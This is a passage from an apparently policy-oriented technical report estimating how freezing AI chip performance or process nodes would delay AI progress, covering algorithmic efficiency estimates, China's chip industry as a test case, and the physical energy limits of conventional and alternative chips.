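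Freezing chip performance adds a delay of one year if algorithms improve threefold a year, and more than 16 years if they improve by only 20% a year. If governments stopped research on algorithms but left chips alone, better hardware would still cut costs 29-fold in ten years. A hardware freeze is therefore a weak substitute for restraining research, but it would add a long delay if research were restrained too.

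Slow trends also add up if an agreement lasts for decades. A gain of 1.15 a year comes to a factor of 4 in ten years and 66 in thirty. The chips needed to break the MIRI agreement's training limit in about ten weeks cost some $5 million in 2025, and a 66-fold fall would reduce that to about $75,000. (A long freeze that collapsed could also release the postponed gains all at once, which is a separate risk.)

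### How fast algorithms improve

The factor of 3 is near the middle of a very wide range of estimates. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running language models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. Any company can offer these models to customers, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of the hardware. After they also divided out hardware improvements, they were left with a factor of about 3 a year.

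That figure is for running finished models, so it is only a stand-in for the cost of training them, but estimates for training are often similar. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated about 3.5 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

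Other estimates are far higher. In February 2026 Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, put the rate at around 10× a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 50×. Ho counts better training data as well as better algorithms, and thinks data may account for most of the gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 9× a year for the developers with the best algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a still higher rate.

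The highest figures come from tracking which model needed the least training computation to match a level of capability that another model had already reached. Latecomers have an advantage because they can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation that went into the original. This rate of catching up is the relevant one for a cheat who wants to copy a known capability, but it is a weaker guide to how quickly anyone could reach a new one.

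The data are also thin. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a rival model, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that monthly gain continued for a year, the computation needed for the same performance would fall 244 million-fold (5^12). Researchers discard such results, but a handful of models can still sway the estimates they keep.

At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay fixed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 one by one and could account for a factor of about 2.1 a year.

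The table shows how the effect of a freeze depends on which estimate is used, with hardware still improving 1.4-fold a year and new nodes contributing a factor of 1.15 to that improvement.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress a year | Ten years become, under a chip-performance freeze | Under a node freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | × 1.6 | 17 | 12 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, training | × 2.1 | 14.5 | 11.5 |
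| Gundlach and colleagues, running models | × 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Epoch AI, training | × 10 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| MIRI, catching up | × 60 | 10.8 | 10.3 |

The uncertainty hardly matters for a node freeze, because the delay is at most about two years per decade. It matters a lot for a chip-performance freeze, because nobody can say with confidence whether stopping all improvement in AI chips for ten years would postpone cheap training by seven years or by less than one.

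### Leaders and followers

A freeze would slow both the access effect (more people can afford a given capability) and the performance effect (everyone gets more capability for the same money). Pilz and colleagues illustrate these effects with three groups: large investors who push the frontier, companies that spend heavily without trying to lead, and individuals or academics with small budgets.

Suppose members of these groups have fixed budgets of $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 for a training run, each a hundredth of the one before. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls 4.2-fold a year, a capability that the leader has just reached becomes affordable to the $10 million company in 3.2 years and to the $100,000 group in 6.4. A freeze on chip performance would lengthen these waits to 4.2 and 8.4 years.

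The freeze would therefore give society one or two more years to prepare for a dangerous capability before it spreads. Pilz and colleagues consider this period critical. A government might use it to require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, or to build defences with the leaders' more capable AI. Whether an extra year is worth a treaty depends on how much of that work is done in that time.

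Actual training costs have sometimes fallen more slowly than 4.2-fold a year. Training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That claim implies that algorithms and hardware together cut the cost about 3.2-fold a year.

A freeze would slow a leader whose budget keeps growing less than a follower on a fixed budget. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If better chips supplied a factor of 1.4, bigger budgets and longer runs supplied the remaining factor of 3.6. With algorithms also improving 3-fold a year, the leader advances 15-fold a year without a freeze and nearly 11-fold with one. Progress that takes ten years without a freeze would take the leader 11.4 years with one, and the follower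 13.

This widening gap could help with defence, but it would also concentrate power in the companies that can spend most. The lead is worth less for abilities that have a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget could add almost nothing. Once a leader reaches the ceiling, cheaper computation only lets followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues also point out that some capabilities favour attack: even a very good model for predicting protein shapes may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

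### When algorithms need computing power

The calculations so far probably understate the effect of a freeze, because they treat algorithms and hardware as independent. Algorithmic progress itself uses a great deal of computing power.

Some innovations reach their full benefit only in large training runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimate that algorithms had become about 3,400 times more efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more in larger runs.

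If this is right, limiting the size of training runs would also limit algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues draw that conclusion and mention regulation as one possible limit. Small developers would also have gained far less from algorithms than the usual estimates suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years. A hardware freeze would therefore matter more for small developers than the earlier calculations imply.

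There are two reasons for caution. A run of 10^16 FLOP takes one H100 only about ten seconds, so it is too small to matter to any treaty. And the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for large runs are extrapolated across several powers of ten.

Researchers also need computing power to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker build their model around this need for experiments. They assume that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and that computing power for experiments is the only input that limits the search. In the long run, this gives a simple relationship:

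*growth rate of algorithms = constant × growth rate of experimental computing power*

If finding better algorithms takes computing power, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves how fast algorithms improve. Each new idea takes more computing power to find than the last, so progress depends on how fast computing power grows, even if the total is still rising.

Adding this effect to the earlier calculation lengthens the estimated delays. Suppose the computing power for both experiments and training grows 5-fold a year. Better chips supply about a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale (log 1.4 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.21), so a chip-performance freeze would slow algorithmic progress from 3-fold to about 2.4-fold a year. A fall in costs that would take ten years without a freeze would then take about 16.5 years, up from 13 in the earlier calculation. Under a node freeze, it would take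 12 years, up from 11.

A freeze would have a much larger effect if spending had already stopped growing, because better chips would then be the only source of extra computing power. In the same model, algorithms would improve only about 1.26-fold a year, and a freeze on chip performance would eventually stop that improvement too. Even without a freeze, though, total progress would be slower than during the investment boom.

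Whitfill and colleagues also used their model to forecast the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system can complete half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays the first system able to do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, even though chips keep improving at their past rate. A chip-performance freeze that removed a fifth of the growth in computing power would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to about nine.

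The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked one of its predictions on two families of language models and found a reasonably good fit, but they don't consider it decisive. They also exclude by assumption the possibility that AI systems might take over the research and keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, which matters most to anyone relying on a hardware freeze.

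*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines that possibility. In Tadepalli's model, AI can speed up its own development by learning to do a larger share of research tasks and by getting more research out of each chip. Both have to happen fast enough. If AI can do only some of the tasks, progress is limited by how fast human researchers do the rest. If it can do all of them but inefficiently, the fixed supply of chips supports too little research.

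Progress kept accelerating without more chips or researchers in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was again the rate of algorithmic progress. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates showed this acceleration, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. If the faster rates are right, a freeze on chip quality would come too late to restrain algorithmic progress, and a freeze on the number of chips might too.

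However, Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run the AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power they would need for experiments and for training new systems, which is the bottleneck in Whitfill's model. The two results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions. Nobody has measured how much this bottleneck would limit AI researchers. Ho thinks limited computing power will probably prevent runaway progress.

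### Stopping the growth of computing power

The AI Futures Project uses its *AI Futures Model* (2025) to estimate when AI will reach milestones such as an "automated coder", a system that can take over all programming work. In early 2026, one of the model's developers posted the results of a run that stopped all growth in computing power for training and experiments. The results show how much the timing of a freeze could matter.

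| Growth in computing power stops | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | 2031 | 4 years |

Freezing chip progress in 2027 would delay the automated coder by nine years, but waiting until 2029 would cut the delay to about one year.

A halt to growth leaves all the existing chips running, so research continues at its current pace at first and then falls further behind where it would have been. In the developer's rough breakdown, experimental computing power accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, so the pace of algorithmic progress eventually drops to around 30% of what it would have been, but this takes years. If the automated coder is only a little over a year away when the freeze begins, most of the necessary computing power is already in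 place.

These dates depend on one forecaster's settings, and the AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts. If an automated coder would arrive before 2030 without a freeze, a freeze in 2027 would delay it by less than nine years. No government has agreed to such a freeze as of December 2026, so the 2029 result may be more realistic.

The run also fixes the total stock of computing power available for AI research, which is a much harsher limit than a freeze on chip quality. Even a cap that held yearly chip output constant would let the stock grow, because most chips from earlier years would still work. To come close to a fixed stock, a cap would have to allow only enough new chips to replace worn-out ones.

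A chip-performance freeze would leave companies free to buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If better price-performance accounts for a factor of 1.4, larger purchases account for the remaining factor of 1.8. The freeze would then slow this growth from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year, which on a log scale is a little over a third of the cut needed to stop it. A node freeze would remove a factor of only 1.15 a year, or about 15% of that cut. The nine-year delay is therefore not a sound estimate of what either freeze would do.

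### China as a test case

Chinese chipmaking is the closest real example of a node freeze. American and allied export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading foundry, from buying the machines that print the finest patterns. It has to build up those patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC as stuck at 7 nm. Epoch AI classes SMIC's best processes as equivalent to 5 to 7 nm and expects them to stay there until at least 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

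Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, but they are far behind Nvidia's. Its Ascend 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is nearly 7 times as fast as the Ascend, and Epoch AI expects the gap to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, when Nvidia's next designs arrive.

The older node explains only part of this gap. TSMC makes the B300 on a 5 nm-class process, which is perhaps 1.5 times as dense as SMIC's best. The B300 also has about twice as much processor silicon. That leaves a factor of more than 2 for chip design, clock speed and power. The older node is also partly responsible, indirectly, for the difference in silicon, because Huawei seems to have chosen smaller dies so that defects would ruin fewer of them. Its previous chip had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the new one has two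 of about 400.

Nvidia's chips now also offer more computing performance per dollar than Huawei's. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei's Ascend 910B was a third as fast as Nvidia's H100 in 2022 but cost a third as much, so the two offered the same performance per dollar. By 2026, assuming prices of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 offered 3.4 times as much 4-bit performance per dollar, though about the same memory speed per dollar.

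Nvidia pulled ahead of Huawei almost entirely without a new process node, so a worldwide freeze on new nodes in 2022 would still have allowed its B300 chip. Huawei's growing disadvantage must therefore come mostly from other limits, including scarce memory, less advanced packaging and low yields.

Huawei's plans also show how much chip performance could still improve under a node freeze. The company intends to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Denser transistors should supply only about 20%, so nearly all the improvement must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei may not manage it, and bigger packages cost more, but SMIC's node doesn't rule it out.

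The extra power is easier to see. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips to outperform a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. It draws 559 kilowatts, compared with the Nvidia rack's 145, and does less than half as much work per watt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the computing power of Huawei's largest known AI data centre at 81,000 H100s' worth and its power use at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. The Nvidia rack needs roughly 0.8 kilowatts for the same computing power in 8-bit arithmetic. China has plenty of electricity, so its companies can accept the extra power use more easily than someone trying to hide a data centre.

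### Why Chinese models have kept up

The gap between Chinese and American AI models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' chips. Huawei's chips trail by three to four years, but DIGITIMES reported in April 2026 that the best models from the two countries were taking turns at the top of performance rankings, with differences close to the margin of error. Rankings can overstate the ability of models that developers have tuned for the tests, but the lag in chips has still not produced a lag nearly as long in models.

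Better algorithms are part of the explanation. The researcher Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese companies had turned to algorithms and engineering because they couldn't match American computing power. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used a tenth as much computation as Llama 3, the next best public model, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. DeepSeek did this partly by reducing how much the model keeps in memory and using only a fraction of the model for each word. These savings are what you would expect if algorithms matter more than chips.

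It would be a mistake, however, to conclude that a node freeze has no effect on AI models. Chinese developers haven't had to rely on chips from the frozen node:

- Many bought Nvidia chips before the controls tightened, and some have obtained them since through smugglers. They can also rent chips in data centres abroad.
- Huawei's own chips have contained foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found processor dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before a ban in December 2024.
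- When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

DeepSeek said in April 2026 that it had optimised its V4 model for Ascend, but that doesn't settle which chips trained it. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that question and other Chinese claims about training on domestic hardware.

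Chinese developers could also learn from more advanced American models, by copying published ideas and by distillation. Under a worldwide freeze, no developer would have an unrestricted leader to learn from. The Chinese record is therefore better evidence of how fast a restricted developer can catch up than of how fast the whole field would advance.

The next few years may provide a cleaner test of a node freeze, though China would also face a shortage of chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Chinese models fall behind, the shortage will be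 at least as likely a cause as the node SMIC makes the chips on.

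## Will physical limits stop the gains without any rule?

Physics limits how much computing a chip can do with a given amount of energy, but AI chips are still a long way from that limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that today's type of chip could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 before reaching it. At recent rates of progress, that would take until the early 2040s. Governments would probably set a freeze near the level of current chips, so physical limits alone would still allow most of the progress the freeze was meant to stop.

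### The least energy a switch can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information always produces some heat. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, so the chip's entropy (a measure of how many states it could be in) falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat:

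*minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2*

T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, or about 0.003 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules). Ordinary chips erase information all the time. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three possible inputs.

A switch that used only kT ln 2 of energy would be useless, because heat would keep flipping it. The chance that random heat carries a switch over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half when E is kT ln 2.

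A chip with 100 billion transistors, a tenth of which switch a billion times a second, makes 10^19 switches a second. Keeping errors down to about one a second requires an energy barrier of 44 kT, which is 63 times Landauer's minimum. Keeping them to one a year requires 61 kT, or 88 times the minimum. Each extra 2.3 kT makes errors ten times rarer, so further reliability takes little extra energy.

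In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) use a minimum of about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules, for each reliable switch. They calculate that one of today's gate-all-around transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules, roughly 100 times as much. Neural networks can tolerate some errors, so a chip built only for them might go below that minimum. At 10 kT, about one switch in 22,000 would fail.

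### From one switch to a whole operation

A single arithmetic operation takes many switches, and the signals also have to travel along wires. Ho and colleagues estimate the energy for both and check whether leakage adds much. They use 4-bit numbers because shorter numbers need less energy and they wanted an optimistic limit.

To estimate the number of switches per operation, Ho and colleagues start from a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs at least 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 because designers can usually save a few. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at any step, so the minimum is about 30 switches per operation. Real chips also need control circuits. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, and even if only a third of them work on those operations, it uses about ten times as many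 as a bare multiplier would. Ho and colleagues therefore allow for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. They put the energy of each switch between 0.03 and 1 attojoule, or about 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum.

Wires use energy because the chip has to charge them up every time a signal changes:

*energy = capacitance per unit length × length × number of wires × voltage²*

On the H100, each switching transistor drives roughly 240 nanometres of wire. Charging that much wire at 0.7 volts takes about 24 attojoules, some 8,000 times Landauer's minimum. Making the wires thinner doesn't reduce this energy much, because thinner wires also sit closer together. Capacitance per unit length stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in every industry roadmap from 2007 to 2022. Ho and colleagues still make a generous allowance for a tenfold improvement.

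They also allow the voltage to fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. This assumption matters a lot, since going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut the energy 49-fold. In theory a transistor can work at 36 millivolts. But each tenfold change in current takes at least 60 millivolts, so at 36 millivolts a transistor would carry only four times as much current when on as when off. According to one paper they cite, practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. If that is right, their middle values imply a limit about three times lower.

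Leakage matters little, because changing a transistor's shape can greatly reduce it. A chip with 80 billion transistors would waste about 520 watts when idle if they leaked as much as older flat transistors, but only about a hundredth of a watt at the best figure for fin transistors. Chips designed for speed leak more than that best figure.

Ho and colleagues combined the estimates by repeatedly drawing a random value from each range and calculating the result. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 sixteen-bit operations per joule. Multiplying four-bit numbers takes about a sixteenth of the energy of multiplying sixteen-bit numbers, so the limit is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's figure.

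The uncertainty is large. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the remaining room could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

### How close the newest chips are

Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which together perform 1.6 × 10^20 16-bit operations a second, or 1.6 × 10^12 per joule. That is only slightly better than the H100, but the Rubin figure includes power for cooling, networking and ordinary processors, while the H100 figure covers the chip alone. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much power a Rubin chip draws, though it probably exceeds 1,000 watts. At 1,000 watts, the chip alone would do 4 × 10^12 operations per joule. Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic is therefore between 70 and 180 times less efficient than the physical limit allows.

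The table puts these figures on one scale.

| Event | Energy in attojoules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, Landauer's minimum | 0.003 |
| One reliable switch, at 100 kT | 0.4 |
| Charging 240 nanometres of wire at 0.7 volts | 24 |
| Switching one gate-all-around transistor | 30–50 |
| One 4-bit operation at the limit estimated by Ho and colleagues | 210 |
| One 4-bit operation in a Rubin data centre, at full speed | 71,000 |
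| One 16-bit operation on an H100, at full speed | 700,000 |

Most of the energy in a Rubin data centre goes into control, moving data, cooling and so on, rather than into switching the transistors that do the arithmetic. Switching today's transistors 30 times would take about 1,200 attojoules, and even 300 times would take only 12,000, a sixth of what a 4-bit operation uses now. Designers can reduce much of the other energy use without smaller transistors, so a node freeze would still leave them a large part of the remaining room for efficiency gains.

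Work per joule in leading AI supercomputers has recently improved by 34% a year. At that rate, a further 70- to 180-fold gain would take 15 to 18 years, hence the estimate of the early 2040s. An error of one standard deviation in the estimated limit would move the date by five or six years. If all of the gain had to come from new process nodes, which improve work per joule by 15 to 20% a year, it would take 24 to 37 years.

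The headline speed of Nvidia's Rubin chip overstates the progress. According to Nvidia's specifications, the figure of 50 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic relies on sparsity. Without sparsity, Rubin reaches 35 petaflops, 2.3 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra rather than 3.3 times. Rubin also has 1.6 times as many transistors, so its speed per transistor is about 1.4 times as high.

### A forecast that GPUs would stop by 2035

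Other forecasts put the end of progress much sooner. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) presents a model in which graphics chips stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, when they would do between 10^14 and 10^15 operations a second on 32-bit numbers.

Epoch AI fitted the model to 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. The number of cores and the "process size" (the number in the name of the process node) together explained 95% of the variation in the chips' speed. Doubling the number of cores made a chip about 1.9 times as fast. Halving the process size with the same number of cores made it about 1.3 times as fast.

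Epoch AI then extended both trends, smaller transistors and more cores, until they hit limits. It assumed that process size could not fall below 0.7 nanometres, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, and would most likely stop somewhere under 3 nanometres. Once transistors stopped shrinking, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until the cores became too simple to perform well. The simplest cores in the data had 600,000 transistors, and the simplest in chips used for AI had about 2.5 million. In the median forecast, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and chips stop gaining cores in 2033.

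The model leaves out stacked chips and doesn't treat heat separately. It also assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their past pace until the shrinking stops, and that programs can keep ever more cores busy.

A more basic problem is that process size is a label rather than a physical measurement. In 2020 an industry roadmap listed the actual dimensions expected at each node. At the node labelled "5", the gate of a fast transistor was 18 nanometres long, and at "0.7", due in 2034, it would still be 12 nanometres long. That is about 28 silicon atoms, so the label would reach the model's hard limit while the gate was still far above it. Tom's Hardware reports that the research institute Imec's 2026 roadmap has nodes called 0.3 nm by 2038, which is less than the width of a silicon atom, about 0.43 nanometres.

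Epoch AI acknowledged the problem and replied that process size had closely followed the smallest dimension of real transistors. That was true of its data, which contained few chips with fin transistors. The objection also doesn't prove that the forecast is too early. If real dimensions stop shrinking while the labels keep getting smaller, speed could level off before the labels reach 0.7 nanometers.

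The chips of 2026 fit the forecast so far. Rubin does 130 trillion 32-bit operations a second on its general-purpose circuits, just inside the range where Epoch AI expected a plateau. If speed doubles every 2.7 years, as in the model, the best chips would reach the top of that range around 2034.

But the forecast is a poor guide to AI chips, because Epoch AI excluded the matrix units that do nearly all of their computation. With these units, Rubin does 31 times as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers as it does in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 270 times as many on 4-bit numbers. Even if the forecast is right about graphics chips, AI chips could still improve for years after 2035.

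### The record of announced limits

Engineers have often announced limits that chips later passed. Some of those limits were real but applied only to a particular material or shape.

In 2000, for example, researchers calculated that the silicon dioxide layer insulating a transistor's gate could not be thinner than about 1.3 nanometres, because electrons would pass straight through it. A perfect barrier needs about 0.7 nanometres, and the roughness of its two surfaces adds another 0.6. Chipmakers reached roughly that thickness a few years later, then replaced silicon dioxide with hafnium compounds, which give the gate the same control through a thicker layer.

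Forecasts of leakage were wrong in a similar way. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. One study that Ho and colleagues cite found that it accounted for less than 2% by 2014.

The limit on voltage held up much better because it depends on temperature, not the material. The same is true of Landauer's minimum and the energy needed for reliable switching. Limits that depend on wire capacitance or the number of transistors per operation are less certain, and most of the 200-fold estimate depends on them.

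Even recent estimates of the physical limit can be misleading. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the floor for conventional chips at around 100 femtojoules per operation and cites Ho and colleagues among its sources. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate is about 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin data centre running at full speed already uses only about 71 femtojoules per 4-bit operation. Anyone who relied on the higher floor would conclude that chips had almost nothing left to gain.

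### The roadmap that slipped

Experts from chipmakers, equipment suppliers and research institutes regularly publish the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which sets out the dimensions that future chips will need. One is the half-pitch of the finest wires, or half the distance from one wire to the next.

IRDS's *Lithography* (2020) projected a half-pitch of 12 nanometres in 2022, 10 in 2025 and 8 in 2028, with no further reduction after that. A later edition, published much less than five years afterwards, delayed 8 nanometres by five years to 2033 and projected 7 in 2034.

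One explanation for the slowdown is that chipmakers have reached a physical limit. The light that prints a pattern arrives as individual photons, and the number that land on any spot varies at random. The usual variation is about 10% for a spot that receives 100 photons on average, and about 1% for one that receives 10,000. A smaller feature receives fewer photons, so its size varies more unless the fab uses more light. The 2020 roadmap projected that the amount of light would rise by about a third with each node. Using more light requires slower or more powerful machines, which makes wafers more expensive.

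Printing smaller features therefore becomes gradually more expensive and doesn't stop at a fixed size. The 2020 roadmap had already concluded that resolution was no longer the main difficulty, and that cost, rough edges and lining up one layer with the next were bigger concerns.

The other explanation is that chipmakers found easier ways to improve chips than printing finer features. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) expected the area of each device to shrink faster than the features that fabs print. For instance, fabs can place connections directly above a transistor's gate instead of beside it, or move the power wires to the back of the wafer. Companies can also join several small chips in one package. If these methods are cheaper than finer printing, a sensible company will use them first.

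Imec's A7 node, due in 2033, keeps the distance between gates at 42 nanometres, a spacing that the 2020 IRDS roadmap projected chips would reach by 2025. Its gains come from making the basic blocks of circuitry shorter and possibly from stacking transistors.

Something similar happened with extreme ultraviolet light, which fabs now use to print the finest patterns. The technology had been on industry roadmaps since 2001 but entered volume production only in the late 2010s. In the meantime, chipmakers printed fine patterns in several passes with older machines. The repeated delays made the technology look like a failure, but it later became essential for making the most advanced chips.

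Chipmakers have found ways to make circuits denser without shrinking the printed features, but these methods add less density than shrinking did. TSMC's step from N3E to N2 raised density by 15%. Density would have stayed flat if chipmakers had found no way around the limit on feature size, and it would have kept doubling with each full node if the new methods worked as well as finer printing.

This matters for a freeze because chipmakers could still make the progress they have postponed. Reducing the half-pitch from 10 nanometres to 8 would in principle fit about 1.6 times as many features into the same area. Stacking transistors could add more, but according to the 2023 IRDS roadmap, the defect rate in each printed layer would have to fall roughly tenfold with every node, many times faster than it falls now. If a government took the slipped date as proof that chips had finished shrinking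 and so imposed no freeze, chipmakers could still pursue both routes.

### Ways past the limit

The 200-fold estimate covers only conventional digital chips. Ho and colleagues exclude several kinds of hardware that might use less energy, including reversible logic, which could in principle go below Landauer's minimum.

Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could avoid it. In reversible logic, every step keeps enough information to run backwards. The circuit also has to recover the electrical energy stored in its transistors and wires, which an ordinary chip turns into heat each time they discharge. It can do this by charging and discharging them slowly. Taking ten times as long loses roughly a tenth as much energy. But each circuit then works more slowly, so an operator needs more of them for the same computing speed. Designers would also have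 to rework their circuits so that signals arrive at matching times. Ho and colleagues consider reversible computing a change of paradigm and don't estimate how likely it is.

Analog computing is a less radical change. A digital chip needs thousands of switches to multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. An analog circuit can store one number as an electric charge that controls how well a transistor conducts. When the other number is applied as a voltage, the resulting current represents their product, and joining the output wires of several such circuits adds their currents. The result is less exact, which matters less for neural networks than for most programs.

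Mamaluy and colleagues want new devices of this kind to use 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, which they describe as 100 to 10,000 times less than today's systems. That comparison seems out of date for the best AI chips. A Rubin data centre at full speed uses about 71 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, or about 140 for a multiplication and an addition together. New devices would therefore have a much smaller advantage than Mamaluy and colleagues suggest, although real programs rarely keep every circuit busy and so use more energy per operation.

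Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it and sending signals only when something changes. This could save a lot of energy, because moving data uses so much. Even the brain seems to spend over thirty times as much energy on communication as on computation. In the comparison by Katti and colleagues, Intel's Loihi 2 chip does 15 trillion operations a second per watt, against 5.65 trillion for the H100. A Rubin data centre does 14 trillion per watt in 4-bit arithmetic, counting the power used for cooling and networking. The comparison is rough because the operations differ in kind, but Nvidia has probably closed most of the gap using conventional technology.

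Neuromorphic chips are also small. It would take about 117 Loihi 2 chips to match one H100's operations per second. The networks that neuromorphic chips run are hard to train, and the software is immature. Chips that calculate inside their memory have a further problem, because their cells vary from one to the next and drift over time. Katti and colleagues think these chips are unlikely to work alongside GPUs in data centres in the near term, and expect them to be more useful in robots and sensors.

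None of these alternatives is likely to replace conventional AI chips soon, but over several decades they make it risky to treat the 200-fold figure as a permanent ceiling. A treaty that defined AI chips by their process node would also fail to restrict them, since an analog chip on an old node might outperform a digital one on a new node.

### AI as a chip researcher

AI could bring chips to the physical limit sooner by speeding up chip research. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit, and that Google had used the simplified circuit in the design of an upcoming TPU. The improvement was small and limited to one circuit.

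AI could also help with printing chips. Before making a chip, a fab has to calculate which mask shapes will print the right pattern. Curved shapes work better than rectangles, but they can increase the data more than tenfold. The 2023 IRDS roadmap predicts that the extra data will encourage the use of AI and graphics chips for the calculation.

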